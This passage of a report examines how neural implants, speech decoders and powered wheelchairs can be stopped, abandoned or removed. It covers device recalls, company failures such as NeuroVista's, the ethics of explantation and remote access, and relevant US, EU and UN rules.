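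A patient whose implant keeps running on its last settings may not notice the lost connection for months. It becomes urgent when the stimulation causes side effects or the patient needs an operation. Infinity stimulators have a "Surgery Mode" that protects them from the electrical tools surgeons use to cut tissue, but someone has to turn it on beforehand with a controller or programmer. A patient who arrives unconscious by ambulance, with the phone still at home, can't do that. Without Surgery Mode, the tools may damage the stimulator so badly that it needs replacing. Abbott gives a rate of additional surgery of 0.13% for DBS in 2025.

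### Wheelchairs that ignored the controls

The SmartDrive is a motor that attaches to a manual wheelchair and helps turn the wheels. Users can set its speed with a dial and press the dial to stop it. In December 2024 its maker, Max Mobility/Permobil, recalled some of the dials because the motor might keep driving or move by itself. While waiting for a corrected dial, users were to press the face of the old one if this happened, according to Medical Design & Development's *Recalled Speed Control Could Cause Wheelchairs to Drive on Their Own*.

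Eight months later the company recalled every dial it had sold, including the replacements. According to the FDA's *Recall Alert*, an unreliable electrical connection could prevent the motor from fully stopping when the user pressed the dial, and the chair could also move with the dial at zero. The company had reported two serious injuries by then, and the design problem had existed since the dial's launch in April 2022. The emergency control recommended in the first recall therefore had the same weakness as the control that was failing. In the second recall, the company offered a wired button or control from a smartwatch instead.

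When the user lets go of a powered wheelchair's joystick, it returns to neutral and the chair normally stops. The FDA's *Electrical Wheelchair Component Correction* describes a software error in joysticks from the Belgian company mo-Vis that could make the chair move unexpectedly even with the joystick in neutral. One person had been injured. The FDA put the recall in its most serious category, yet the company recommended updating the software at the joystick's next annual maintenance, which for some users could be most of a year away. Telling users to stop using the joystick immediately might have left them unable to move around, but an earlier home visit to update the software would have avoided both risks.

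A wheelchair can also stop when nobody wants it to. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Quantum Rehab* (2026) covers 1,102 units. If a user selected "Remind Me Later" on a maintenance message from Quantum Rehab's R-TRAK controller, the message could reappear while they were driving, and the chair might then brake suddenly and throw them out. If the message appeared while the chair was stationary, the control system might crash and not be ready to drive. Users could prevent the problem themselves by turning off the reminder feature, but they needed a dealer appointment for the permanent fix.

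These faults had little to do with AI. A loose connection and a reminder message were enough to defeat a stop control or trigger a stop. An AI system that steers a wheelchair would still depend on the same kinds of wiring, brakes and software.

Atalante X, a powered exoskeleton for rehabilitation centres, could lose its balance sideways and make the patient fall. A working stop would not have solved this, because cutting the power wouldn't hold the patient upright. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Atalante X* (2025) tells certified operators to keep at least one hand on the handles throughout each session while the maker, Wandercraft, improves its training. The recall involved only three US units.

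### Why there is no recall of a speech decoder

Two recent recalls of speech devices concerned their power supplies, not errors in the words they spoke. Under the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TD Navio Midi* (2026), owners of a Tobii Dynavox device have to send it away for repair because its battery might move, short-circuit and overheat. They can keep using it until then if it shows no signs of trouble. The recall notice mentions free shipping but no replacement device for use during the repair. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall ProSlate Speech Generation Devices* (2021) added warnings about damaged chargers and cables.

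Tobii Dynavox says in its Navio manual that the device should never be a user's only means of communicating important information. This is good advice for anyone who has another way to communicate, but a person who has lost every other way can't follow it.

The FDA seems to have recorded no recall of an AI decoder for speech or movement by early December 2026. The closest entry, ICIJ's *Device Recall component of NeuroPort Array brain monitoring device*, concerns a holder for the tool that inserts a brain electrode array.

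This absence is weak evidence that decoders are safe. Most are still in trials, where researchers can correct a fault in one person's system without a public recall, as Harrell's team did with the bug on day 412. Few people have these implants, so rare faults may not have shown up yet. A fault as rare as Abbott's MRI-mode problem would be expected to affect 0.04 of the 67 people that Xing and colleagues cite. Decoder faults may also be hard to recognise. Patients notice when stimulation stops, but a wrong word looks much the same whether a software bug or an ordinary decoding error caused it.

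Some BCIs have reached the US market. The FDA has authorised IpsiHand, a hand exoskeleton that stroke patients control through a BCI during rehabilitation (Freethink's *FDA authorizes mind-controlled exoskeleton for stroke rehab*). It has also cleared Precision Neuroscience's electrode array for up to 30 days in the body (Practical Neurology's *FDA Clears Brain–Computer Interface Device*, 2025). Neither device is a speech decoder that somebody uses at home all day, so their safety records can't substitute for records of that use.

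### A switch that others might reach

None of these recalls involved an attack, but an implant that accepts wireless commands from a clinician might also accept them from someone without authorisation. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy*, examine what such control would mean for patients. They knew of no attack on a DBS system at the time, but pointed to documented attacks on insulin pumps, pacemakers and BCIs.

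An attacker could switch off a stimulator without knowing anything about the patient, so a remote "off" command is among the easier ones to misuse. For some patients, losing stimulation would also be dangerous. Attacks tailored to one person could worsen particular symptoms or alter mood and impulses. With a speech BCI or a robotic arm, an intruder could take away the user's speech or movement, or perhaps produce words or movements that seem to come from the user.

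The intruder might also be a relative. In one of the paper's invented cases, Betty has DBS for anorexia but becomes reluctant to continue treatment because she sees the illness as part of who she is. Her worried parents consider taking control of her stimulator. Pugh and colleagues argue that a well-meant takeover could, in some circumstances, strengthen certain aspects of a person's autonomy, for instance by restoring abilities they need to pursue their own plans. Even if it did, parents with secret access could use it again whenever they disliked one of her decisions. If Betty's capacity to decide is in doubt, somebody should assess it openly.

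### How much remote access is worth having?

Refusing all remote access would also harm patients. Patients improved sooner in the trial of Abbott's remote system, and a trip to the clinic may exhaust somebody with severe symptoms. The main choice is when remote access is open and what a person can do with it. One option is a remote shutdown that is always available, and another is a session that the user opens for a limited time, with a record of every command.

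| Situation | Local control only | Remote shutdown always available | Limited sessions opened by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic is far away | User has to travel for changes | Clinician can stop the device, but a shutdown doesn't improve the settings | Clinician can adjust it from a distance |
| Somebody steals a clinician's login | No effect | Thief could stop any device the login reaches | Only devices with an open session are exposed |
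| A manic patient refuses help | Somebody has to be there in person | Clinician can act at once | Clinician can't act without an exception agreed beforehand |
| The user's phone fails | User needs a spare controller | No help if the connection runs through that phone | No help if the connection runs through that phone |
| The company's servers fail | No effect | Remote stop is unavailable | Remote help is unavailable, but local controls work |

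Time-limited remote sessions seem the best default for deep brain stimulation (DBS), combined with local controls that work without an internet connection or a company account. The user would approve each session on their own controller, and remote access would end automatically after perhaps an hour. This judgement is based on how the devices failed, since the recalls don't compare these arrangements.

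A log can help a patient and clinician find out why a device stopped, though it can't keep an intruder out. A Liberta patient whose stimulation went off on day 50 had no obvious way to tell a software fault from an accidental tap or somebody else's command. The log should record who gave each command and when, in a form the patient can read. It should also cover the manufacturer's updates, because an update can interrupt treatment or change how the controls work.

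The exception for a manic patient should be narrow. The patient could agree in advance to let a named clinician open a session without fresh permission and lower stimulation to a setting they have already tested together. A remote command to cut stimulation to zero would risk sudden withdrawal with nobody in the room to help.

The case for remote shutdown is weaker for a speech decoder. If the research team finds a serious bug, it can tell the user and offer to restore the previous version. Until that version is restored, the user can decide whether a faulty voice is better than none. Remotely stopping a moving wheelchair or robotic arm could itself cause an injury. Whoever sends the command may not know that the chair is halfway across a road or that the arm is holding a hot drink, so it is safer to let the current movement finish and block the next one.

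## What happens when the trial or the company ends?

A funder can stop an implant by no longer paying for repairs, software and clinic visits. If nobody else pays, the device may keep working for months or years, until a battery dies or a cable breaks and nobody can replace it. Those who end the funding are usually thinking about a budget or a failed investment round, and may never have considered any particular user.

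Specialists call this abandonment. M3 India's *Experts discuss the dark likelihood of abandoned brain implant technology* summarises a proposed definition, under which a company or research team abandons people if it doesn't tell them what to expect, doesn't provide the support an implant needs over its lifetime, or doesn't deal with urgent problems such as an infection. The definition makes an exception for unsuccessful trials, because there may be no point in supporting an implant that doesn't work. Even then, researchers should keep participants fully informed and offer them appropriate support.

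Joyce Esser got her account back after she contacted ElevenLabs. Users abandoned by a company that has closed have less recourse, because the company can no longer reverse its decision.

### Two systems that restored hand movement

The US company NeuroControl sold an implant that let people with tetraplegia grasp objects. A stimulator in the chest made the hand muscles contract, and the user controlled it by moving the opposite shoulder, without brain electrodes. According to Russo's *Help in a technological no-man's land*, 250 people had the system and were happy with it, but the company went out of business in 2001 and left them without technical support.

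The closure ended support for all 250 people at once, whatever state their implants were in. Russo doesn't report how much warning they had. They could keep using the system until something broke. The shoulder sensor and control unit sat outside the body, so another company could in principle have replaced them without surgery, but it would have needed the specifications and an incentive to serve only 250 customers.

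The second system did use a brain implant. Ian Burkhart, who has a spinal cord injury, was the first person with quadriplegia to regain hand movement with such a system, according to Battelle's *What It’s Like to Live With an Experimental Brain Implant* (2026). From 2014 to 2021 he took part in a trial run by Battelle, a non-profit research organisation, and Ohio State University. About 100 electrodes near his motor cortex recorded his brain activity, a computer worked out how he wanted to move his hand, and a sleeve of electrodes on his right forearm stimulated the muscles. He could eventually play guitar solos in the video game Guitar Hero.

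Accounts of why he lost the implant differ. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that funding ran out after seven and a half years and he had to have the device removed. Others cite an infection. Both could be true, since an infection could explain the removal and a lack of money could explain why he didn't get a new implant. It is unclear who made the decision and how much notice he had, so his case is weak evidence that funders order the removal of working implants.

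Battelle (2020) announced in October 2020 that Burkhart was testing an early version of a home system in his apartment. The controls had once filled a table and now fitted on the back of his wheelchair. The researchers thought a marketable device was three to five years away. Burkhart can't have had much reason then to expect that his implant would be removed the following year.

Researchers can also set the end date before the surgery. *Neuromotor prosthetic to treat stroke-related paresis* describes one stroke survivor who received a movement BCI in autumn 2020. Surgeons removed it in January 2021 because the trial was planned to last three months. The removal was already scheduled when, a week beforehand, the participant developed a scalp infection around one of the sockets, a risk that the consent form had mentioned.

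### Implants for sight, pain and headaches

The larger cases of abandonment involve implants that don't produce speech or movement. They are useful for comparison because hundreds or thousands of people had received the same product when its maker got into trouble.

| Implant | What stopped | Who decided | Notice | What users could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second Sight's retinal implant, which gave blind people limited vision (more than 350 people) | Production in 2019, then upgrades and repairs | The company, which was short of money | One user heard from an employee who had just lost her job | Look for second-hand parts |
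| Nuvectra's spinal cord stimulator for chronic pain (about 3,000) | The maker's support, after it filed for bankruptcy in 2019 | The company | Not reported by Russo | Hope for a buyer, or find a clinic that could still adjust the device |
| Autonomic Technologies' headache implant (over 700) | Use of the control software, from late 2019 | The company, which had run out of money | Not reported by Russo | Maintain it themselves or go without |
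| NeuroVista's seizure-warning implant (one user's account) | The trial, its support and then the implant | The company, which couldn't find investors | Her neurologist told her in 2013 | Delay the removal and look for money |

When companies like these fail, surgeons usually leave the implants in place, according to Implant Register's *The human cost of neurotechnology failure* (2022). Removing them may be too expensive or risky, or may seem unnecessary, so the user keeps a device that nobody is responsible for.

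In November 2019, Neurotech Reports wrote that Nuvectra might recover from bankruptcy, or that a larger company might take over some or all of its products. Nuvectra's patients had no obvious say in the outcome. A buyer may also want a company's technology for future products and have little interest in people who already have its devices.

A treatment can work and still disappear, as the headache implant did. It did well in placebo-controlled trials and gained European approval in 2012. Arne May, a neurologist who led some of the trials, said it worked "remarkably well" (quoted in the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *What do you do when your neurological-implant company goes under?*, 2022). A year after Autonomic Technologies ran out of money, Neurotech Reports pointed out that investors bear most of the loss when a new treatment fails, but users bear it when the treatment works and the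 company fails.

The journalist Liam Drew describes how Markus Möllmann-Bohle, one of the few people who still benefit from the implant, uses it. When he feels pressure building around his left eye, he uses a home-made sling to hold a wand the size of a mobile phone against his cheek. Radio waves from the wand make the implant send electrical pulses into a bundle of nerve cells. He decides when each treatment starts, and the company never needed to send a command, but he depended on the company for software and working parts.

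Russo reports that Möllmann-Bohle, an electrical engineer, has kept his device working himself with a great deal of effort. For most of the others, the device stopped working long ago, and their severe pain has returned.

A speech decoder would probably be harder for its user to maintain. Harrell's BCI runs on computers in his home, so it wouldn't stop as soon as his research team lost its funding. But the team maintains the software, and he couldn't do that himself. Without that maintenance, the decoder might work for a while and then fail because of a fault that an engineer could have fixed quickly.

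### The removal Rita Leggett opposed

Rita Leggett, an Australian woman, had had severe epilepsy since she was three. Before she received her implant, she couldn't go to the supermarket alone and rarely left the house, the ethicist Frederic Gilbert said in the Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman’s brain changed her life*. NeuroVista's implant monitored her brain activity and warned her of a coming seizure so that she could take medication. She came to trust herself for the first time. "We became one," she says of the device in *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*

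After three years, in 2013, her neurologist told her that NeuroVista had run out of money and that the implant would have to come out. The company had spent $70 million on the technology and the trial. The people running the trial were sympathetic and let her keep the device for as long as they could. But if the battery had run out, a wire had broken or the wound had become infected, the company could no longer have helped her.

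*Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025) reports that Leggett and her husband looked into a second mortgage to keep the implant. She eventually agreed to surgery to remove it. She described switching the device off as the start of mourning, and was confused, disoriented and anxious after losing it.

Headlines have described the removal of Leggett's implant as forced. She consented to the surgery, so that is misleading if it suggests that surgeons ignored a refusal. But she wanted to keep a working implant with somebody to look after it, and NeuroVista's collapse had already made that impossible. She could choose only between surgery and an implant that would eventually fail inside her head. Some ethicists call this "forced explantation" because the patient can't influence the circumstances that make removal seem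 necessary.

Her experience shows that someone can consent to the removal of an implant and still strongly oppose it. A trial that records only her signature would miss her opposition. Because this is one person's experience, it can't show how often people grieve for an implant.

Leggett could argue her case in her own voice, but someone who speaks through a BCI would have to argue theirs through the device they were about to lose, and might be unable to complain afterwards.

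### What is known about removing implants

Vooijs and colleagues reviewed 100 publications about the removal of implants in the brain or spinal cord. Medical complications, most commonly infection, came up as a reason for removal in 83 of them, faulty hardware in 44 and lack of benefit in 26. These are counts of publications, so they don't give the proportion of patients who had an implant removed for each reason.

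The review is also a poor guide to speech and movement implants. Only seven of the publications were about BCIs, while 66 were about DBS. The researchers left out reports on four or fewer people, which would exclude the studies of Harrell and the Utrecht woman. In 44 publications, "explantation" could also mean a repair or a new battery, after which the patient still had a working device.

Money rarely appeared as a reason, possibly because most of the publications came from medical journals, and researchers seldom asked patients about it. One publication described two people with Parkinson's disease who couldn't afford urgent replacements for their stimulators. Both developed the kind of severe crisis that can follow a sudden loss of DBS. Their treatment was established and its makers were still in business, so a user can lose support even when neither the trial nor the company has ended.

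Vooijs and colleagues found few accounts of what patients thought, and no study that systematically assessed people's mental health before and after an implant was removed. One woman in a trial of deep brain stimulation for depression said that removal would take away the treatment she felt was keeping her alive. Other people want their implants removed, and the evidence doesn't support assuming either preference.

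The physical risks are a little clearer. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface* covers 14 people who received movement BCIs in the BrainGate trials, which Harrell later joined. Five chose to have the electrodes taken out after more than a year, and three of these removals had no complications. In one of the other two, a piece of tissue a few millimetres across, including some of the brain's surface, came away with the electrodes. The participant had no symptoms from this and went home the next day. In the other, surgeons left parts of two wires behind because cutting further seemed unsafe. A sixth person kept the electrodes and had only the socket removed.

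These results suggest that removal is usually manageable, but five people are too few to estimate the risk of a rare injury. The five also had research surgeons who knew the device, while someone whose implant fails ten years after the trial may have to rely on a surgeon who has never seen one.

### Who plans for the end?

The best time to decide what will happen to an implant is before surgery, and research ethics committees can insist on it. Bassil and Jongsma (2025), in *To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants*, asked 11 Dutch committees how they had assessed trials of neural implants. Only three, which had reviewed 29 trials between them, agreed to answer. The others mostly cited a lack of resources or legal concerns.

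The committees had discussed removing the device in eight of the 29 trials and access to it after the trial in 12. Most of the trials tested deep brain or spinal cord stimulators, which Dutch hospitals already offer as standard care, so the committees could assume that participants would still have a doctor afterwards. Only two trials tested brain-computer interfaces, whose users have no such fallback, and the committees had discussed what would happen when each of those trials ended.

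Before one of the BCI trials began, participants learned that they would have four options when it ended. The choice would involve the participant, the family and a neurosurgeon, preferably with psychological support.

| Option | What the user keeps | What somebody has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Remove everything | No implant | Surgery, aftercare and another way to speak or move |
| Remove some parts | Some inactive hardware | Surgery and checks on what remains |
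| Keep using the implant | Speech or movement | Repairs, software and clinical support |
| Leave it in, switched off | The hardware, and perhaps a chance to restart it | Treatment if it causes an infection or other problem |

The committees also changed some plans. One objected to removing implants after a year if participants were benefiting. In another trial, the manufacturer could have ended its agreement to pay for the system and its battery if it considered further treatment "inappropriate, impractical or inadvisable". These grounds were vague, and the company could have used them years later, when a participant already had an implant. The committee told the researchers to use a standard contract that didn't allow this.

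Other participants were less well informed. In one trial of spinal cord stimulators, participants learned their options only after the trial had ended. In another study, patients read in one place that the battery would last three to six years and in another that it could last 12 years. Bassil and Jongsma worked from the committees' summaries, so some discussions may have gone unrecorded.

A trial can also end because the BCI doesn't work, and then the question is how long to keep trying. *Ethical Considerations in Ending Exploratory Brain–Computer Interface Research Studies in Locked-in Syndrome* (2018) describes a man who was probably conscious but almost completely paralysed. Researchers read questions aloud to him several times but couldn't get a reliable answer. His wife thought he had answered some with his eyes, but the researchers couldn't confirm it.

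The usual tests for stopping a trial didn't help. One is whether experts are still unsure which of two treatments is better, but this study wasn't comparing treatments. The other is whether the study exploits its participants. The paper relies instead on the researchers' duty, as people the participant and his wife trusted, to act in his interests. This seems right, though it leaves a lot to the researchers' judgement. Stopping would end the burden of sessions that weren't working, but it might also end his last chance to tell anyone what he wanted.

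### Do researchers owe participants continued support?

The ethicist Joseph Fins has proposed a duty of non-abandonment. As Hansson (2021) explains in *The ethics of explantation*, this duty makes a trial's investigators and sponsors responsible for continuing care and its cost as soon as a participant has the implant.

Many trials have fallen well short of this. Hansson describes a trial of DBS for depression in which some people improved and wanted to keep their stimulators. The project would pay for either removal or a rechargeable battery. Anyone who wanted to continue treatment had to pay the remaining costs or find a donor. According to the researchers he cites, most sponsors don't pay even for removal or the battery.

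One objection is that participants agreed to an experiment with no promise of benefit, and the consent form may have said that the device would be removed. When a trial tests whether an implant works, the sponsor can't know beforehand that it will be worth supporting for life. Participants may mistake research for treatment. One person interviewed after a trial said he hadn't really focused on the end, except to hope for some relief.

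Zhao and Lin (2026) reply in *Consent in flux* that a person's dependence on an implant grows after they consent. Before surgery, someone can understand the risks and still not know what it will be like to rely on the device. Years later, they may use it to speak or act without thinking about it. In an earlier interview study, one participant said a robotic arm "became my arm". Zhao and Lin accept that the original consent was valid but deny that it settles whether surgeons may remove the implant now.

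In their view, a competent person's present wishes should normally outweigh what they agreed to earlier. A speech BCI doesn't impair its user's judgement the way the Dutch man's stimulator did, so there is no similar reason to prefer the earlier decision. If Harrell had once signed a form agreeing to removal and now refused, he would know more about living with the implant than he did when he signed.

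Zhao and Lin therefore want researchers to treat leaving a study and having the implant removed as separate decisions. A participant could stop attending research sessions and still keep the device, with support. They also want researchers to ask for consent again as participants come to depend on the device, and ethics committees to keep reviewing trials while people have implants.

Zhao and Lin's argument rests partly on the claim that a device can become part of a person's sense of self. The evidence is thin. It comes mainly from Leggett's case and interviews with small numbers of users, and they don't try to estimate how common the experience is. Practical dependence is a stronger basis. The Utrecht woman needed her implant to ask for suctioning at night, so losing it would have endangered her whether or not it felt like part of her.

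The reply works well against a surgeon who wants to enforce an old consent form, but less well against a funder who has no money. A right to refuse surgery doesn't oblige anyone to repair the implant, so Leggett could have won the argument about consent and still lost the device. Her dependence on the implant doesn't by itself create a duty to pay. That duty needs a further basis, such as the researchers having invited her to depend on the implant and learned from her use of it. That seems a good reason for them to share the cost, but it doesn't show that their duty is unlimited.

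The other main objection is that unlimited duties would prevent useful research. Some clinicians and ethicists argue that researchers shouldn't have to pay even for a removal that a participant wants if paying would make the research unsustainable. Hansson rejects this. Participants have a right to leave a trial at any time, and he argues that a trial that can't afford to honour its participants' rights shouldn't take place.

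The costs suggest that Hansson is right about removal. Vooijs and colleagues cite an average of $12,729 for removing a DBS system. NeuroVista's trial had 15 participants, so removing all their implants at that price would have cost about $191,000, or less than 0.3% of the $70 million the company spent. A different device might have cost several times as much to remove, but the total would still have been a small part of the budget. The cost of lifelong support is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how long a participant will live or which parts will need replacing.

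People who use neural devices seem to favour sharing responsibility for maintaining them. Parsons, Skolnik and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 users in the United States for *Ethical implications of neurotechnology in industry-academia partnerships*. The users wanted to keep access to experimental devices after trials, and thought that companies, doctors, researchers, insurers and patients should all take some responsibility. Half had used only non-invasive technology such as brain scans, and none was recorded as using a BCI to speak or move. People who would lose their voice without a device might be less willing to share responsibility for maintaining it.

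If five parties share responsibility, each can wait for another to act. A user therefore needs one named organisation to call when the device fails, even if several others help pay.

### What would keep an implant working?

The simplest remedy is for the sponsor to set money aside before the first operation. The money has to be out of reach of the company's creditors, or it may be lost when the company goes bankrupt and patients need it. The sponsor also has to decide how long to fund support. Five years would have been too short for the Utrecht woman, who was still using her implant almost every hour of the day five years after her surgery.

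Companies could pay into a common insurance fund that would support users when one of the companies fails, since ordinary health insurers generally don't pay for experimental implants. To use invented figures, if one company in five failed while people still needed its implants, and supporting each stranded user cost $100,000, the fund would need $20,000 for each implant, plus its running costs. It would also need large reserves, because companies tend to fail together when investors lose interest. Nuvectra, Autonomic Technologies and EndoStim, which made an implant for digestive disorders, all got into trouble in 2019.

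Funding isn't enough to repair a device if nobody understands how it works. George Kouvas, who co-wrote *Building resilience when neural implants are abandoned*, studies what he calls "neuroabandonment". Russo reports that Kouvas wants companies to prepare an exit plan from the start and share technical standards, so that another company can take over. He also wants consent forms to mention the risk of abandonment explicitly.

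Besides plugs and batteries, the plan for a speech BCI would have to give a new team the decoder's software, the model trained on the user's brain activity and instructions for recalibrating it. An independent organisation could hold these and release them if the company closed. It would need to guard the implant's access codes, since publishing them with the specifications could let a stranger send commands to the implant. The user's recordings might help train a replacement decoder, but they are private, so the user should decide in advance who may receive them.

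Spare parts help only when a part fails. The Utrecht woman's new transmitter kept her implant powered but couldn't help when her brain signals changed. Spare batteries also deteriorate in storage, and replacing an implanted one means another operation. Hansson thinks manufacturers should make batteries last longer, but notes that they may have little reason to when they profit from replacements.

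A user might also want to keep an implant that no longer works, because surgery to remove it has risks and the electrodes might become useful again if another team took over. Hansson proposes that an implant should count as part of the patient's body if it does something that an organ normally does. The patient would then have a strong right to it for as long as it stayed in place.

A speech BCI replaces a normal ability, so its electrodes would probably qualify under the rule. But Harrell's electrodes can't produce a word without the computers on his cart, which aren't implanted. Leggett's implant might not qualify at all, because no organ normally predicts seizures. A rule based on how much a person depends on the device would protect her better.

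Keeping an inactive implant can also be unsafe. The implant may make an MRI scan dangerous, and a socket through the skin can become infected whether or not the electrodes still work. The BrainGate participant who gave up the socket and kept the electrodes may have had the better compromise. Users have a real choice only if somebody will pay for either removing the implant or keeping it. Zhao and Lin report that the Chinese province of Hubei has set a price of 3,139 yuan for removing an invasive BCI, and worry that hospitals will treat removal as the default if there is no comparable arrangement for keeping one. This matters more now that China has approved a BCI for restoring hand movement, which brings such implants into ordinary hospitals.

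If none of these remedies is available, early notice is the most valuable thing a company or research team can still give. A person who is going to lose a speech implant needs time to set up another way to communicate and practise with it while the implant still works, as the Utrecht woman did. A month's notice is too short for that.

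## What do law and regulators require?

A regulator can stop a working implant, and so can the ethics committee that approved its trial. Most binding rules are meant to ensure that somebody can stop an unsafe device, and far fewer help a user who wants to keep their device running.

| Instrument | Who can stop what | Does it bind now? |
|---|---|---|
| US consent rule for trials | The participant can leave the trial | Yes |
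| US rules on device trials | The sponsor must end a trial, or part of one, that poses an unreasonable risk; the FDA can withdraw its approval | Yes |
| FDA guidance on implanted BCIs (2021) | Creates no power to stop; research teams should describe on-off controls and criteria for removal | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People assigned to oversee a high-risk system can interrupt it | For medical devices, from 2 August 2028 |
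| UN disability convention | Creates no power to stop; states must respect disabled people's legal capacity and chosen means of communication | Yes, for states that have ratified it |
| UNESCO recommendation on neurotechnology (2025) | Creates no enforceable power to stop | No |
| Declaration of Helsinki (2024) | The participant can leave; sponsors and researchers must plan for access after the trial | Only where a law, contract or ethics committee applies it |
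| Colorado's wheelchair repair law | Creates no power to stop; owners can get parts, tools and software | Yes, in Colorado |

### Leaving a US trial

The United States has no commercially available implantable BCI, according to *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a paper from NSCEB, a US commission on biotechnology and national security. An American who speaks through an implant is therefore almost certainly in a trial, as Harrell is, and trial rules determine most of what can happen to the device.

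Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), researchers must tell participants that they may leave at any time without losing benefits to which they are "otherwise entitled". This rule still applies, but the quoted words limit how far it protects someone who depends on an implant. Harrell is entitled to ordinary medical care whether or not he stays in the trial, but probably not to an experimental decoder. If he left, the rule wouldn't oblige anyone to keep his decoder working.

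Where appropriate, researchers must also explain what happens to people who withdraw, and when an investigator may end someone's participation without their consent. US law thus allows researchers to sometimes remove a participant who wants to stay, as long as the consent form covered this.

### Halting the whole trial

A trial of an implanted BCI needs approval from the FDA and from an institutional review board (IRB), the US name for a research ethics committee. The sponsor is the company, university or researcher responsible for the trial, and investigators run it at each site.

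An investigator who learns that a device has harmed someone in a way nobody anticipated has at most 10 working days to tell the sponsor and the IRB, under *§ 812.150 Reports* in eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The sponsor must then investigate immediately. If it finds an unreasonable risk, the regulations require it to stop the trial, or the part that creates the risk, as soon as possible, and no later than 5 working days after that finding or 15 after first hearing of the problem, whichever comes first. If the investigator and sponsor both took the full time allowed, people could go on using the device for five weeks after the investigator learned of the harm.

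A sponsor has the option of stopping only part of a trial. If the danger comes from the operation, the sponsor could cancel future surgeries and let people who already have implants continue. Restarting a halted trial of a high-risk device requires approval from both the FDA and the IRB. The regulations' section on sponsors' responsibilities sets deadlines for stopping but doesn't require sponsors to keep a participant's device working.

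The FDA can withdraw approval for reasons other than danger to participants. Under eCFR's *§ 812.30 FDA action on applications*, it can also do so if a report contains an important false statement, if consent is inadequate, if the device seems not to work, or if the sponsor doesn't answer a question in time. The FDA normally has to offer the sponsor a hearing first, but it can skip the hearing if continuing would pose an unreasonable risk to public health. A participant has no right to a hearing under this rule, even if she stands to lose the device she speaks with.

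The same rules governed the 280 days when Harrell could use his BCI only with a researcher present. Sponsors generally need the FDA's approval, and sometimes the IRB's, before changing a trial's plan. Participants may use an experimental device only under an investigator's supervision, though Harrell's later use at home shows that this doesn't have to mean a researcher in the room.

A trial's sponsor can make smaller changes to a device first and notify the FDA within five working days, if the changes don't significantly alter the device's design or basic principles of operation. A software update that moved or removed one of the user's controls might qualify. This provision doesn't require the sponsor to ask the user, although the trial's own protocol or ethics committee might.

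### What the FDA recommends for implanted BCIs

The main US document on these implants is the FDA's *Implanted Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) Devices for Patients with Paralysis or Amputation* (2021), which gives companies and researchers non-binding advice.

A team seeking permission for a trial should describe the software that turns the device on and off or switches between its outputs, and every button, alert and safety feature. It should also describe the physician's and the patient's control units "if available", a condition that means FDA doesn't assume the patient will have one. The team should show that no single component's failure would create an unacceptable risk. An eye tracker that carries all of a user's stop commands would be an obvious component to examine.

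The FDA expects that a care partner may have to attach the electrodes and start the system at home. It recommends that trials measure care partners' safety and whether they have the time, attention and physical ability to help. Harrell's study reported no such data.

The protocol should also specify which safety problems would require removing the device or ending someone's participation. Participants can then find out before surgery what might end the trial. But they also need to know who would support the device if the trial stopped for some other reason, which these criteria don't cover.

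Under the recommended criteria for choosing participants, teams should consider recruiting people who can speak or type and excluding anyone who relies on a ventilator, as the woman in Utrecht did. There are good medical reasons for caution, and a team can justify an exception. But criteria like these tend to exclude the people with the fewest other ways to communicate, so trials that follow them will produce little evidence about how a halt affects someone with no other way to communicate.

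The FDA has changed this guidance little since 2021. A cover note refers to a 2023 update that affects how companies document their software, and the FDA's *Regulatory Overview for Neurological Devices* still lists the 2021 version as final.

Newer advice on AI may matter more for speech decoders. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess them before and after they go on sale (FDA, 2026). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's priorities for the following year include drafting guidance on generative AI and finalising guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. Future guidance could cover the language models that choose a user's words, but the FDA's work so far gives users no control over those models.

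### Whose stop button does the EU require?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement for a stop control. Companies that make "high-risk" AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that halts it in a safe state.

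The Act gives these powers to the people "to whom human oversight is assigned". The organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A rehabilitation clinic might choose a therapist. It could choose the disabled user instead, but it doesn't have to. A speech decoder could apparently comply with Article 14 even if a nurse could silence it and the person speaking through it couldn't.

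A system used at home may have no overseer. Someone who uses an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes isn't a deployer under the Act, so neither a user in Harrell's position nor his wife would have a duty to assign one. The manufacturer would still have to build in a way to oversee the system, and it would make sense to design this for the user. The Act offers some support for that, because makers of high-risk systems must meet EU accessibility requirements, but the two directives it cites mainly cover websites, apps and certain consumer products and services.

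Several of the systems in earlier sections may fall outside Article 14. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk only if an independent body has to assess the device before sale. Implants need that assessment. Powered wheelchairs are generally in the lowest risk class, and their manufacturers certify them themselves, so Article 14 may not cover software that steers one. An adaptive stimulator that only compares a brain rhythm with thresholds set by a clinician may not count as AI under the Act. Joyce Esser's cloned voice wasn't a medical device, and reading messages aloud isn't on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses.

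Article 14 wouldn't have helped Esser much in any case. It requires that an overseer be able to stop a system but places no limit on stopping one that works properly.

None of this binds makers of medical devices yet. The amendment of July 2026 postponed their high-risk duties from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It set an earlier date, 2 December 2027, for the separate list that includes uses such as hiring and credit scoring. A system already on sale when the duties begin generally has to comply only if its maker later changes the design significantly. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where these duties would not apply to them directly. If legislators agree, Article 14 might apply to implants only through later rules on medical devices.

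### The right to speak through a machine

Article 21 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities protects communication more directly, by requiring states to ensure that disabled people can express themselves through "all forms of communication of their choice". The convention's definition of communication includes augmentative and alternative methods and accessible technology, which is broad enough to cover a speech decoder. Public officials must accept these methods when they deal with disabled people.

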